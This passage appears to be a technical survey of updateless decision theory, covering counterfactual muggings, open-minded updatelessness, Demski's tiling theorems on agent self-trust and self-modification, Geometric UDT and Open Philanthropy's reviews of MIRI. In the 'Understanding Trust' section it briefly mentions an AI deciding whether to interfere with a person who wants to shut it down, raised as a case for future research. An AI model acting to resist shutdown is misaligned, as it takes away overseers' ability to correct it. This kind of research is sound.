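Yudkowsky objected that Soto had misdescribed updatelessness, which does not mean refusing to learn. An updateless agent, he said, learns a fact and then responds as its past self would have wanted, which is exactly what stops information from harming it. It should never need to stay ignorant unless some perverse agent punishes it for knowing things, and that agent should lose by doing so.

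For example, an agent can compute the digit of pi and use it to win a straight bet, then pay Omega as if it had never computed it. Soto agreed, and admitted to having caricatured updateless agents as scared of information. The difficulty was that the past self has to decide which later actions may depend on which facts, and a fully updateless agent is stuck with that decision even if it is a bad one.

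Another commenter also thought that "updating or not updating" was the wrong description. The agent can know what a predictor will do, choose its policy without using that knowledge, and then immediately apply the policy to that knowledge. This keeps the reasoning behind the policy simple enough for the predictor to follow. It is a good description of how an agent should handle Agent Simulates Predictor, but it doesn't specify what the agent may use while choosing the policy.

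Yudkowsky's remark about perverse agents relies on others being unable to profit from bullying. One commenter on Soto's argument suggested how to arrange this. In the earlier game of Chicken, if Ben learns that Ann has committed to going straight, and goes straight himself with probability q, her commitment is worth 1 − 11q, as before. If they had tossed a coin for who swerves, each would have expected 0, so Ann regrets her commitment if q is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. At 10 percent, Ben expects −1.9, compared with −1 if he always swerves, so making bullying unprofitable lowers his expected payoff by 0.9.

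Soto also wanted to resist bullies but doubted that this wish settles anything. For example, Ann might have committed to punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs from hers. Whether Ben's policy deters her depends on what she expected before she met him, and agents with different priors can choose conflicting policies.

Soto also doubted that greater intelligence would make such clashes disappear. As a Go player improves, it beats humans more easily but has no easier time beating a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. Smarter agents can find better ways to cooperate and better ways to take a larger share. Soto gave less than a 50 percent chance that most superintelligences would share a high level of updatelessness and coordinate easily.

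### Revising the prior

Even if the trade-off is unavoidable, an agent might still choose a less dangerous balance between learning and commitment. Macé, Clifton and Kollin were concerned that an early AI system might commit itself before it had thought of everything relevant. Their *Open-minded updatelessness* (July 2023) distinguishes being uncertain about a possibility from never having thought of it. It proposes an agent that revises its prior when it becomes aware of a new possibility, then checks whether its plan still looks best under the revised prior.

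An agent may decide to pay Omega without ever having considered No-mega, who rewards only those who would refuse. If it later thinks of No-mega, it asks what probability it should have assigned at the start to meeting each of them. If it settles on 40 percent for No-mega, it changes its policy, because refusing is better at anything above about 31 percent. It does not condition on having met Omega or on how the coin landed.

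A later comment on the proposal said that philosophical reflection could also give the agent reason to revise its prior. For example, the agent might discover better principles for choosing one. The wiki entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, defines the idea broadly as letting some probabilities change without fully updating on evidence.

The first reason is easy to apply to a digit of pi. The agent already knew that the digit could be even or odd, so computing it reveals no new possibility, and the agent still pays. The second reason is harder to apply because reflection is itself a kind of computation. An agent needs a way to tell a better principle from an ordinary result that it should leave out of the prior.

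Soto saw open-minded updatelessness as a way to choose sensible partial commitments within the trade-off, not a way to avoid it. Others could still exploit an agent they expected to change its mind. A defender replied that an agent with a specific reason to expect exploitation can include that in its prior and stop revising. Without such a reason, it would be arbitrary for the agent to assume that being open-minded will hurt it.

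### Paying every week

In August 2024, Demski defended open-minded updatelessness with a counterfactual mugging that repeats every week forever. Omega asks for the usual $100, but this time the prize is $10,000. Each week it makes the same offer about the same coin toss. In the logical version, it uses the same binary digit of pi every week.

A UDT agent pays every time, because each payment looks as good under the prior as the first did. After 100 weeks it has given away $10,000 for the sake of a world in which pi is different. Demski expected many readers to feel foolish by then, even if they had been happy to pay at first.

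Several commenters did not share this intuition. One pointed out that the example is just a single mugging with payment in instalments. Demski conceded that it persuades only people who already have the intuition, and preferred another example, Lizard World.

Suppose the prior gives a 1 percent chance to living in a world run by lizards, who pay $100,000 to anyone whose policy on Earth would be to update and refuse Omega. With Omega's usual stakes in the other 99 percent of cases, refusing is worth 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000 and paying is worth 0.99 × $450 = $445.50. The UDT agent therefore refuses Omega, no matter how much evidence it sees that it lives on Earth. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, but a broad prior includes many hypotheses like the lizard world.

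One commenter expected opposite lizards to cancel out. Demski admitted overstating the danger but doubted that everything would cancel. Dai noted that an ordinary Bayesian agent could also spend its life avoiding apples because its prior includes a god who rewards this after death. Demski thought the problem was worse for UDT, because methods that help an updating agent deal with such a god don't help UDT deal with the lizards. Dai thought the task was to work out philosophically what a prior should contain, rather than to solve a problem about learning.

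Demski proposed a condition called Eventual Learning. At time t, the agent follows UDT with the beliefs it would have had after updating up to an earlier time f(t), where f keeps growing. Suppose it learns the repeated digit in the first week, and in week t uses its beliefs from week t/52, rounded down. It pays a total of $5,100 over the first 51 weeks and refuses from week 52 on. If the digit had been the other one, it would have collected $510,000. If Omega instead uses a new and sufficiently hard digit every week, the agent's old beliefs never include the current one, so it always pays.

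Demski offered this as an illustration and did not insist that every rational agent satisfy it. Soto objected that in any week the agent still either updates or doesn't, so the trade-off is no weaker. Demski saw no contradiction, because the aim was to get some of the benefits of both learning and commitment over many weeks.

A second idea, which Garrabrant and Diffractor had both suggested, treats the possible worlds as parties to a bargain. Suppose the agent has $500 and Omega will make the offer five times. A standard solution from bargaining theory maximises the product of what the agent ends up with in the two worlds, assuming that both would have nothing without a deal:

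| Times it agrees to pay | Money in the world where it pays | Money in the world where Omega pays | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The agent pays twice, whereas an agent that maximises the average pays all five times. This result depends largely on the assumption about having nothing without a deal. In the world where the agent pays, it could keep its $500 by refusing, and Demski acknowledged that it gains nothing from the bargain in that world. The mugging would have to be part of some larger deal.

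### Which prior to give an AI

Demski also imagined that people had found the correct human utility function and could build an AI that follows UDT. They would still need to choose its prior, and they would want it to match their own. Nobody can write down the human prior, so the AI would have to learn it. If there were two candidate priors and one would lead to catastrophe, people would want the AI to find out which was correct and drop the other.

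Slepnev thought that ordinary UDT could already do this. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long computation reveals which is which. A UDT agent with that description as its prior does the computation and opens the envelope with the $100, or opens neither if it doesn't have time to finish, because its policy already includes how to use the answer.

Demski replied that this works only if each hypothesis cares about its own world alone. Suppose an AI thinks it equally likely that what matters is rainbows or puppies, and it will see evidence of which is right. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows matter, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 if puppies matter, because puppies are harder to make. But some hypotheses are "nosy neighbours", which also assign value to what happens in the other world. If both do so fully, the expected values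 are:

| Policy | Each hypothesis values its own world | Each hypothesis values both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Make whatever the evidence favours | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make the opposite of what the evidence favours | 0 | 95 |

In the last column, the AI makes rainbows even after it learns that puppies matter. Slepnev asked whether it makes sense to value paperclips even in a world where you value staples. Demski answered that a hypothesis could assign value to whatever happens in certain computations, some of which are good models of other worlds. Even if such hypotheses are nonsense, a broad prior will contain them, and they are hard to remove without learning.

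The usual argument against updating is that an agent that revises its prior may want to replace itself with a more updateless one. Demski replied that nobody had proved that a UDT agent wouldn't also rewrite itself, and that one with a bad enough prior probably would.

### Updating only on computations

A commenter on Soto's argument proposed a simpler compromise, in which agents update on everything they compute but never condition their prior over universes on what they observe. Such an agent pays when Omega tosses a coin, but refuses if Omega instead uses a digit of pi that the agent has computed.

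The commenter thought that the agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so commitment races should end reasonably. It could also still cooperate in the Newcomb-like problems common in real life. But it would do badly in logical counterfactual muggings, which the commenter expected to be rare. If they did come up, the agent could bind itself in advance, perhaps by building another agent.

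The first advantage has an exception. Suppose the agent knows that a mugging on some digit is coming but hasn't computed the digit. At this point, paying has an expected value of $450, but if the agent computes the digit first, it will refuse to pay and can expect nothing. Unless it can commit to paying beforehand, it has a reason not to compute the digit.

One of Soto's two objections was that there is no sharp line between computing and observing. Soto traced this point to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied that truths divide cleanly into those that depend on meaning alone and those that depend on the world, but was unsure whether it matters in practice. The commenter saw no difficulty, because one can define an agent by its prior, its observation channel and the calculations it performs internally. Someone else defended the distinction by noting that unlimited computing power would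 settle every digit of pi but not how a coin lands. Still, an agent can read a digit on a calculator's screen or work it out in its head, and if it updates only in the second case, its answer to Omega depends on how it learned the digit.

Soto was more worried by the objection that other agents might not follow the rule. If everyone gave up the advantages of ignoring computed facts, Soto would be happy to do the same. But superintelligences might begin with very different priors and commit before their beliefs converged. Telling them to use the correct decision theory wouldn't solve this, because they might also disagree about which theory is correct. An agent gains little by binding itself in advance, since it must choose its commitment before it has thought much about the situation.

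The commenter accepted losing some value in such cases. Because Soto's examples seemed to show logical updatelessness causing disasters, the commenter asked for a realistic example of bargaining in which it helps. The number game that Soares and Fallenstein took from Slepnev comes close to such an example. An agent known to insist on 5, whatever it computes, would give the human a reason to write 5 instead of 9.

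## New constructions and theorems about self-trust, 2024 to 2026

An agent that defers to its early beliefs needs to consult them about situations it had not thought of when it held them. If those beliefs are a table of statements and their probabilities, most of the statements the agent later asks about will be missing. UDT1.01, which Diffractor proposed in 2024, replaces the table with an algorithm that answers the later agent's questions from what the early agent knew.

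An ordinary logical inductor, by contrast, has explicit prices by day n for a number of statements polynomial in n, but an agent comparing policies has exponentially many questions of the form "if I take action A in situation h, how does my expected utility change?" The prices also depend on one another, because a trader can check any price before it places an order. Computing one price therefore requires computing all the rest.

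### How long the early beliefs may take to answer

Given enough time, an algorithm will compute the digit of pi and refuse to pay Omega. Diffractor lets thinking time grow only in proportion to the length of the question. A stricter limit would leave too little time to read the question. Writing the position of the trillionth digit of pi takes 13 symbols, and writing the position of the quadrillionth takes 16. The algorithm therefore gets slightly more time for the second question, but far too little to compute either digit. It treats even and odd as equally likely, so the agent pays.

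If Omega instead bases its game on whether 206892346 is even, the agent refuses to pay, because the number's last digit shows the answer. It also refuses if the game depends on the third digit of pi, which the early agent had memorised.

Under this rule, the agent's answer depends on how Omega names the digit. If Omega names the billionth digit by saying "1 + 1 + 1" and so on for several months, the agent has time to compute the digit while Omega is talking, and it refuses. Diffractor was happy with this result, though it means the agent can give different answers about the same digit.

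The rule also helps with Demski's puzzle about a 100-digit number that may be prime, where the agent refused, then paid, then refused again as it applied more tests. Checking whether a number is divisible by 2, 3 or 5 takes time proportional to its length, which the rule allows. A number that passes all three checks has about a 1.6 percent chance of being prime, which is above the 0.99 percent at which paying becomes worthwhile. A full primality test takes longer than the rule allows, so the agent pays. But the rule doesn't fix the constant of proportionality, and a larger constant gives the agent time to try 7, 11 and 13 as well. The designer therefore still has to choose a stopping time, though from a narrower range than in policy selection.

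Diffractor thought the rule could also help an agent deal with weaker agents, a situation that raises the same difficulty as Agent Simulates Predictor. The stronger agent can decide using its early beliefs, which are simple enough for the weaker one to follow.

### A market with floors

To get prices that the agent can query one at a time, Diffractor imagined a hotel with infinitely many floors, with every statement of length n on floor n. Each day, a trader takes money from a bank on the ground floor and walks up, betting on statements as it goes. It must obey two restrictions:

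- When it places orders on a floor, it may use only prices from that floor and the ones below, on that day or earlier days.
- It may spend only the money it has carried up to that floor or left there on an earlier day.

The first restriction makes the prices computable. To price a statement on floor 5, the market solves for the prices on floors 1 to 5, today and on earlier days, and each of these is a finite problem. The second restriction lets a trader bet on infinitely many statements without overspending, since nobody has to add up all its bets to know that it can cover them. When a statement is proved, the bank works out how many shares of it the trader had bought and pays the trader on the ground floor the next day.

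One of several difficulties Diffractor reported is that the first restriction rules out some trades that would normally exploit inconsistent prices. An agent's current estimate of its utility should equal the estimate it expects to have tomorrow. If the market prices today's estimate at 40 and tomorrow's at 60, an ordinary trader can profit by buying the first and selling the second. In the hotel, the statement about tomorrow's estimate is longer and sits on a higher floor, so a trader on the lower floor cannot use its price. Diffractor had relied on such a trade to argue that an agent would want to rewrite itself to run a particular algorithm, and had not found a replacement for the trade.

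Another difficulty is that UDT1.01 relies on estimates of how much the agent's behaviour in each situation affects its overall expected utility, and it behaves sensibly only if most of these effects are small. The estimates come from market prices, and in a thinly traded market a fraction of a cent can move a price a long way. A malicious trader can therefore cheaply make the agent's behaviour seem enormously important in a vast number of situations, and the agent may then lock in terrible decisions. An auction would force the trader to put up more than a trivial sum for each claim, but Diffractor had not worked out how to run one.

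The highest floors also cause trouble. Suppose a trader starts with $8 and leaves half its remaining money on every floor. It reaches the tenth floor with less than two cents, and a rival that carries $1 straight there has 64 times as much to spend. If the trader never leaves any money behind, it may never get any back, because the bank cannot distinguish money still on its way up from money lost in bad bets. A trader that takes large sums to very high floors must wait a very long time for repayment and cannot correct anything in the meantime.

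Diffractor was fairly sure that prices on day n could be sensible for statements up to any fixed multiple of n in length, and probably up to any polynomial in n. Early beliefs about longer statements will be worthless. The plan was for a very late agent to notice that its early selves think its behaviour barely affects them, and to consult a more recent self instead. This works only if the estimated influence shrinks with distance in time, which a cheap manipulation of the estimates would prevent.

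### Agents that leave themselves alone

Even if an agent had better early beliefs, showing that it is reflectively stable would require a proof known as a tiling theorem. In August 2024, *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) acknowledged that UDT still had no known tiling theorem, even for ordinary observations.

Earlier work on tiling studied agents that act only on proofs, accepting a successor if they can prove it is safe. Such an agent has difficulty accepting a copy of itself, because it would have to prove that whatever it proves about safety is true. Löb's theorem, which causes the trouble in Troll Bridge, prevents this. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) examines a simple case where a program cannot prove itself safe, and restores its self-trust with a small change to the rule.

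Demski and colleagues took a different route in *Understanding Trust*. Stuart Armstrong had observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, but he did not use this to prove a tiling theorem. *Understanding Trust* says that an agent at one moment trusts itself at another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that other self. Demski and colleagues hope that later versions of the theorems will also cover trust between different agents, such as a person deciding whether to rely on an AI, or an AI deciding whether to interfere with a person who wants to shut it down.

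The formalism treats self-modification as an action that forces the agent to give certain answers to certain observations. It pairs each such action with one that looks the same from the outside but changes nothing. For example, an agent could rewire itself with a soldering iron or only pretend to do so.

For example, suppose an agent can rewire itself on the morning before Omega tosses its coin, so that it will pay if the coin lands heads. Under the policy "rewire in the morning, and refuse on heads", the agent will still pay, because the rewiring overrides the refusal. Replacing the rewiring with its twin, and the refusal with the payment that the rewiring would have forced, gives "pretend to rewire in the morning, and pay on heads". Demski and colleagues repeat this until no self-modification remains, and call the result the effective policy, written eff(π) for a policy π. They assume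 that it always exists and that the order of the replacements does not matter.

The theorem for UDT 1.1 also needs a fairness assumption, that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Without something like this, an environment could simply punish agents for leaving themselves alone. The proof is then short. Removing self-modifications from eff(π) changes nothing, because there are none left, so π and eff(π) have the same effective policy. By fairness,

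E[ U | the agent's policy is π ] = E[ U | the agent's policy is eff(π) ]

Therefore, for every policy that involves self-modification, there is an equally good one that does not, so a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. In the example, both policies are worth $450.

Demski and colleagues did not find this very satisfying. A UDT 1.1 agent chooses its entire policy in one calculation, so no part of it has to trust another. They wanted a theorem that holds even when the earlier agent cannot predict what the later one will do, as in Vingean reflection.

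### Trusting a choice one cannot predict

UDT 1.0 looks more promising for this because it chooses one answer at a time and remains uncertain about the others. But it has the coordination problem from the game with $10 and $20. An agent with that problem would have a reason to rewrite itself as a UDT 1.1 agent, so any tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude such cases.

One way is to assume that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of that policy's answers also looks at least as good when judged alone. This is false in the $10 and $20 game, because "always say $20" is the better policy, yet saying $20 on heads looks like a mistake to an agent that expects to say $10 on tails. Where the assumption holds, the theorem follows. Suppose that on seeing o the agent strictly prefers to modify itself. Its effective policy is as good as its actual one, so the effective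 policy's answer to o must look at least as good as modifying itself. That answer involves no self-modification, which contradicts the supposition.

The agent's self-trust comes almost entirely from Demski and colleagues' assumption that its decisions are good. They describe this assumption as bold and unjustifiable.

In their third theorem, the agent reasons about its own procedure. A self-modification can force only one other answer, which cannot itself be a self-modification. The five-step proof compares an action today that would force the agent's answer tomorrow with the best ordinary action.

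1. Forcing tomorrow's answer is worth the same as using the harmless twin today and giving that answer tomorrow anyway. This is a more detailed fairness assumption.
2. That is worth no more than the best possible pair of an ordinary action today and an answer tomorrow.
3. The best pair is worth no more than the agent expects to get if tomorrow it gives "whichever answer belongs to the best pair", without knowing which answer that is. Demski and colleagues call this faith in joint argmax.
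4. The agent is certain that the answer in the best pair is also the one that will look best tomorrow on its own.
5. The agent is certain that tomorrow it will follow UDT 1.0, and so will give the answer that looks best. It can therefore expect as much from its best ordinary action today as from the best pair.

Self-modifying is therefore never strictly better than not doing so. The agent needs to know the rule it will use to decide tomorrow, but not what it will do.

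### Where the proof needs logical omniscience

Step 3 is easy for a logically omniscient agent and hard for any other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answer A is worth 10 and answer B is worth 6, and that the agent has good estimates of both. It is still unsure how its own comparison of the two will come out, and gives a 25 percent chance to a slip that makes it choose B. Then "whichever answer comes out best" is worth

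0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9

and the agent would give up as much as 1 to force A. An omniscient agent already knows what its comparison will output, so it has nothing to gain. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing exactly how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it comes close to breaking their own rule against predicting the later agent.

Steps 4 and 5 also require the agent to be certain about the results of its own calculations, including calculations about what it expects to expect. There is a theory of probability that can refer to itself in this way, but no computer could carry it out.

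The omission matters most in the logical counterfactual mugging. All three theorems use a single prior, which the agent applies both when it considers modifying itself and when it meets Omega. A logically omniscient agent refuses to pay and has no reason to change itself, so the theorems are correct that it is stable. A real agent that will compute the digit in the afternoon has a reason to rewrite itself in the morning, because its afternoon self will use different probabilities and refuse. The theorems do not rule this out, because step 5 assumes that the later self decides by the same prior.

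### Acting as if one had updated

Demski and colleagues also sketched a requirement for the prior in the logical case. An agent that defers to its early beliefs about mathematics should still be able to benefit from what it learns later, because those early beliefs can be almost arbitrary. Their example is a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely and Omega shows the agent some practice tosses before the real one.

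Suppose all ten practice tosses land heads. The probability of another head is then 11/12. If Omega, on tails, considers what the agent would have done after the same ten tosses, paying is worth

11/12 × (−$100) + 1/12 × $1,000 = −$8.33

and a UDT 1.1 agent refuses. (After nine heads in nine tosses it would be indifferent.) If Omega instead awards the prize with a probability that averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the ten heads make no difference, and the agent pays. In both cases it uses the same original prior. It behaves as if it had updated on the practice tosses exactly when Omega's hypothetical holds them fixed.

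The general condition comes from splitting expected utility into branches, one for each observation o that the agent might make:

E[ U | policy ] = sum over o of P( o | policy ) × E[ U | policy, o ]

An agent can choose its answer to one observation as an ordinary updating agent would if that answer affects neither the probabilities of the branches nor the value of the other branches. The 2018 post on universal inductors had similarly concluded that an agent should update on whatever stays fixed in the predictor's hypothetical. Demski and colleagues wanted early beliefs about mathematics to have this structure too, so that a terrible prior would do damage only where there is a specific reason not to update.

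Writing the formula for computations requires defining an observation. One proposal is to use the agent's entire list of current probabilities, because thinking changes beliefs in ways that no list of proved statements captures. A policy then assigns an action to each possible list. The size of these lists is a problem, because a sentence that states all of tomorrow's probabilities is much longer than any sentence to which a logical inductor assigns a probability today.

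Sam Eisenstat had proposed a solution in unpublished work called Bayesian logical induction. It leaves the prices of short sentences almost unchanged and sets the prices of very long ones so that tomorrow's beliefs are what today's become after conditioning on "tomorrow's price list is Q". Suppose a statement costs 60 cents today and there are two possible lists for tomorrow, one with a price of 90 cents and one with a price of 40. Today's probability w for the first list has to satisfy

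w × 0.90 + (1 − w) × 0.40 = 0.60

so w is 40 percent. Finding a proof now looks like making an observation, which is what the two-update problem had seemed to prevent.

However, the constraints are too weak, because an inductor can meet them by being certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's. Whenever a price does change, the inductor must condition on something it considered impossible, and it has no useful opinion in advance about what it should do with its new beliefs. Demski and colleagues suggest further constraints, such as requiring the expected value of A + B to equal the sum of the separate expected values. Soto suggested another, that an agent that believes a general law should also believe its instances, even when they are very long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some such combination would give a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 with logical uncertainty, but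 they have not proved one. The version of UDT that Demski and Soto built in 2023 had not led to a theorem either.

Eisenstat had earlier proved a different kind of tiling result, for an agent that chooses between two actions each turn by comparing a logical inductor's expected values. Under certain conditions, the inductor eventually learns to trust the agent's own sequence of actions over any other that an efficient algorithm could produce, even if the agent is not omniscient. But the trust extends over only a fixed number of steps, and the theorem requires an efficiently computable limit on how long certain estimates take to converge, which logical inductors generally lack. The result also applies only eventually, whereas an agent considering whether to rewrite itself has to decide now.

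### The second paper and a repeated game

Demski's second paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops the sharp distinction between self-modification and other actions. According to *Understanding Trust Project Update* (Demski, 2026), the first paper had a special class of actions whose effects were certain, while the second treats every action as having some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski called this an incremental improvement. It describes physical agents more realistically, since they can damage themselves by accident or fail when they try to change themselves.

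After Demski gave a talk at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University, Garrabrant suggested adding communication between instances of a UDT agent. In writing notes from October 2025, Demski describes using Anthropic's Claude 4 model to help fill in the details of the theorem. Demski's initial informal proof sketch was wrong, and several drafts followed.

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, by a mathematics PhD student who signs as Ed, tries to remove the assumption of omniscience from the third theorem of *Understanding Trust*. The first step is simple and seems correct. If the agent's trust in its later choice falls short by at most ε, then self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε, because the rest of the proof doesn't magnify the error. In the example with A worth 10 and B worth 6, the shortfall was 1, and the agent would give up at most 1 to force A.

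In the next step, the agent can learn. It faces the same pair of choices repeatedly, and each combination of choices has a fixed true value. The agent follows a theory of bounded rationality that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer published in 2023, in which competing hypotheses recommend actions, predict rewards and lose influence if those rewards don't arrive. If the agent's estimates track the true values and its probabilities are well calibrated on the comparisons it relies on, its average preference for self-modification falls to zero.

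The proof also has to guarantee step 4, that the answer in the best pair is the one that looks best alone. It first assumes that the agent's two choices are statistically independent and that one of today's actions is best whatever happens tomorrow. In the first of two alternatives, the agent only has to check that the action it actually takes today is best for every answer tomorrow, but it may settle for less than the best possible outcome. In the second, the agent commits to trying every combination infinitely often, though ever more rarely, and reaches the best average without any assumption about the values. This commitment is useless to an agent that acts only once, and dangerous if some combination does permanent harm.

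An agent's average distrust can fall to zero even if the agent wants to rewrite itself infinitely often. Suppose it strongly wants to do so in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and never in between. That is 100 of the first 10,000 rounds, or 1 percent, and the share keeps shrinking. The theorem allows this, although the agent needs only one successful attempt to rewrite itself.

The treatment of time is a bigger limitation. In each round, the proof uses the same current prices to evaluate today's action and tomorrow's answer, and it explicitly excludes any later estimate the agent might reach by thinking further. That is a reasonable way to model an updateless agent, but it assumes away the conflict that makes the logical mugging hard. The morning agent and the afternoon agent disagree because the afternoon agent has new prices. In the next round, the agent chooses by the new prices and does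 not defer to the old ones, so the theorem does not guarantee that it pays Omega.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* also argues that its conditions on learning are necessary as well as sufficient, but their necessity does not seem to follow. The paper reasons that the agent must lose something on average if rewards fail to track the true value of some combination. But an agent that always picks the best combination anyway loses nothing, however erratic the rewards are. The sufficiency result is the useful one, and it doesn't depend on the necessity claim.

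### Bargaining between hypotheses

The tiling theorems hold the prior fixed, whereas open-minded updatelessness lets it change. *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025), from November, uses ideas from Macé and colleagues to turn the earlier notion of a bargain between possible worlds into a definite rule. If the bargain fails, the agent follows the policy that an updating agent would. Otherwise it picks the policy that maximises the product of the gains over that default for each hypothesis in the prior.

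In Demski's example with rainbows and puppies, an agent using Geometric UDT makes whichever the evidence favours. It does this even when both worlds matter equally under each hypothesis, where an agent using ordinary UDT would make only rainbows. Every extra rainbow means fewer puppies, so no change from the default would be acceptable under both hypotheses.

When the hypotheses can trade, the result differs from both UDT and updating. Suppose puppies are twice as easy to make in the world where rainbows matter, and rainbows twice as easy in the world where puppies matter. With suitable invented numbers, the policies compare like this:

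| Policy | Value if rainbows matter | Value if puppies matter | Average | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make whatever the evidence favours (default) | 100 | 45 | 72.5 | 0 |
| Always make rainbows | 300 | 0 | 150 | Not allowed |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 135 | 67.5 | Not allowed |
| Make the opposite of what the evidence favours | 200 | 90 | 145 | 100 × 45 = 4,500 |

UDT with even odds always makes rainbows, because 150 is the highest average. Geometric UDT chooses the last policy, which doubles what each hypothesis gets by default. An ordinary UDT agent with a prior of 60 percent on puppies would choose it too. Demski points out that, in general, the bargain amounts to following UDT with a fairer prior than the agent's honest one. The fairer prior keeps the agent from completely abandoning people whose values turn out to take more resources to satisfy, which can happen under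 the honest prior.

A commenter asked why this was an improvement. If each hypothesis values an outcome equally whichever world it occurs in, the commenter argued, finding out which hypothesis is true serves no purpose, and the agent should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make. Demski answered that it depends on what the even odds represent. If they are a person's actual preferences, the commenter is right. If they express uncertainty about what the person truly values, always making rainbows risks an avoidable catastrophe, and the bargain is safer whichever hypothesis is true. The commenter thought the assumption of indifference between worlds made this distinction irrelevant, and the exchange did not settle the matter. Demski defends the bargain by requiring a guarantee under each hypothesis rather than the highest average, and someone who accepts only the average as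 a standard has no reason to adopt that requirement.

The rule also fails in a more practical way when two hypotheses have exactly opposite values. Any gain for one is then a loss for the other, so the best available product is zero, however much the remaining hypotheses could gain by trading. A broad prior of the kind that machine learning uses will contain many such pairs. Demski suggested requiring agreement only from a winning coalition of hypotheses, chosen so that it almost certainly includes human values.

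Whether Geometric UDT pays Omega depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. If "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" are separate hypotheses, the agent refuses, because paying would yield $100 less than the default under the first. If a single hypothesis covers both, no separate hypothesis loses by the payment, and the agent pays as ordinary UDT would. The old problem of choosing which mathematical facts to ignore therefore becomes the problem of choosing how to divide the prior.

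### Who supplies the prior

Demski developed this last idea in *Coherent Care* (Demski, 2026), an essay written in preparation for another tiling theorem. *Coherent Care* mainly argues against the view that updating and updateless theories do not disagree, because the first are about choosing the best action and the second are about choosing the best policy. The researcher Cole Wyeth holds a similar view, and treats action theory, policy theory and agent theory as separate fields. On that view, an agent that refuses Omega has chosen the best action but has a bad policy, and the two judgements do not conflict.

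*Coherent Care* argues against this using a different definition of a decision problem. Philosophers usually describe an agent's beliefs and available actions at a single moment and ask what the agent should do. Demski prefers to define a problem as a process into which one can put any decision procedure to see how well it does. The process may consult the procedure several times, about real or imagined situations, but may not read the procedure's code.

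Under this definition, some procedures do not fit some problems. In the Smoking Lesion, a standard philosophical example, a gene causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. If everyone followed causal decision theory, which recommends smoking, then smoking would no longer be a sign of the gene, and the statistics in the example would be false. Demski calls a problem calibrated if the beliefs given to the procedure match what happens, and he considers it unfair to blame a procedure for its choice when they don't.

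There are at least two ways to make this precise, and they favour different theories. In the looser version, Omega can ask what the agent would do on seeing something that never really happens. UDT is then the best procedure because it has the highest average result. In the stricter version, the agent must know, in Omega's hypothetical, that it may be imaginary. Such an agent can often reach the right answer by updating, for example when it suspects that it is Omega's simulation. Demski leans towards the looser version because it covers more problems, but accepts that the two might be equally general.

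The essay acknowledges a gap in the argument for UDT. For each problem that is calibrated in the looser sense, UDT specifies a procedure that does best, but no single procedure does best on all such problems. A problem gives the agent its current beliefs and options, but not the prior those beliefs came from. Someone has to supply that prior along with the procedure, and Demski leaves open, among other questions, which mathematical truths it should contain. Causal and evidential decision theory succeed on fewer problems, but neither needs the prior.

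The gap is wider when the problem uses a fixed digit of pi. *Coherent Care* judges a procedure by its average result over what the process might do, which for a coin toss includes both faces. If the problem uses the 10,000th digit, the process produces an even digit every time, and a procedure that pays loses $100 every time. Paying comes out ahead only if someone enlarges the problem to include other digits, or replaces the true probabilities with those of a reasoner who has not computed the digit. The essay's argument therefore supports paying when the problem uses a coin toss, but not when it uses a single digit.

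The essay's last argument is about what makes something an agent. Demski describes an agent as a large collection of parts and decisions that serve a shared purpose, as a shark's skin and teeth do, and thinks good advice should not set them against each other. The shared purpose does not have to be a shared set of probabilities. An agent might be unsure what it cares about, possibly including which world counts as the real one. If every fact bears on what it cares about, it may update on everything and refuse Omega without conflict between its parts. If it is certain what it cares about, it should not update at all. Demski had not worked out the details of the cases in between.

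He also suggested that an agent could keep its prior alongside its current beliefs and revise both. This would be a form of open-minded updatelessness, meant for cases where the agent comes to think in entirely new concepts, as people and AI systems may have to do before they can trust each other.

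## Whether the problem matters for trained systems, 2016 to 2026

Demski hopes that research on self-trust will eventually help people decide when to rely on an AI. A solution to logical updatelessness would help with that only if AI systems face situations like the logical counterfactual mugging, and if the solution applies to systems that learn how to reason in training instead of following a decision theory that someone wrote down. Critics doubt both conditions, and often mix these doubts with the claim that the problem has no solution. But the three claims are independent. For example, AI systems may constantly face a problem that nobody can solve.

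### Open Philanthropy's doubts

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed MIRI's research to decide how much money to give it. Open Philanthropy asked for MIRI's most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and received five. Four dealt with logical uncertainty and one with how a program can reason about programs like itself. None was about updatelessness, so the review is more relevant to the research programme than to this problem.

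Four technical advisers, including Christiano, and eight outside academics took part. They found most of the work difficult but unimpressive, and the total seemed comparable to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems are deep-learning models, so this is close to the case they had in mind. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years but gave $500,000, though it called its judgement about the research's relevance particularly tentative.

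One of the five results was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential, so no outside academic reviewed it at the time. A leading machine learning researcher later reviewed it very favourably, and Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gives this as a main reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical because of the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it saw a stronger case that MIRI's research had some chance of being extremely valuable.

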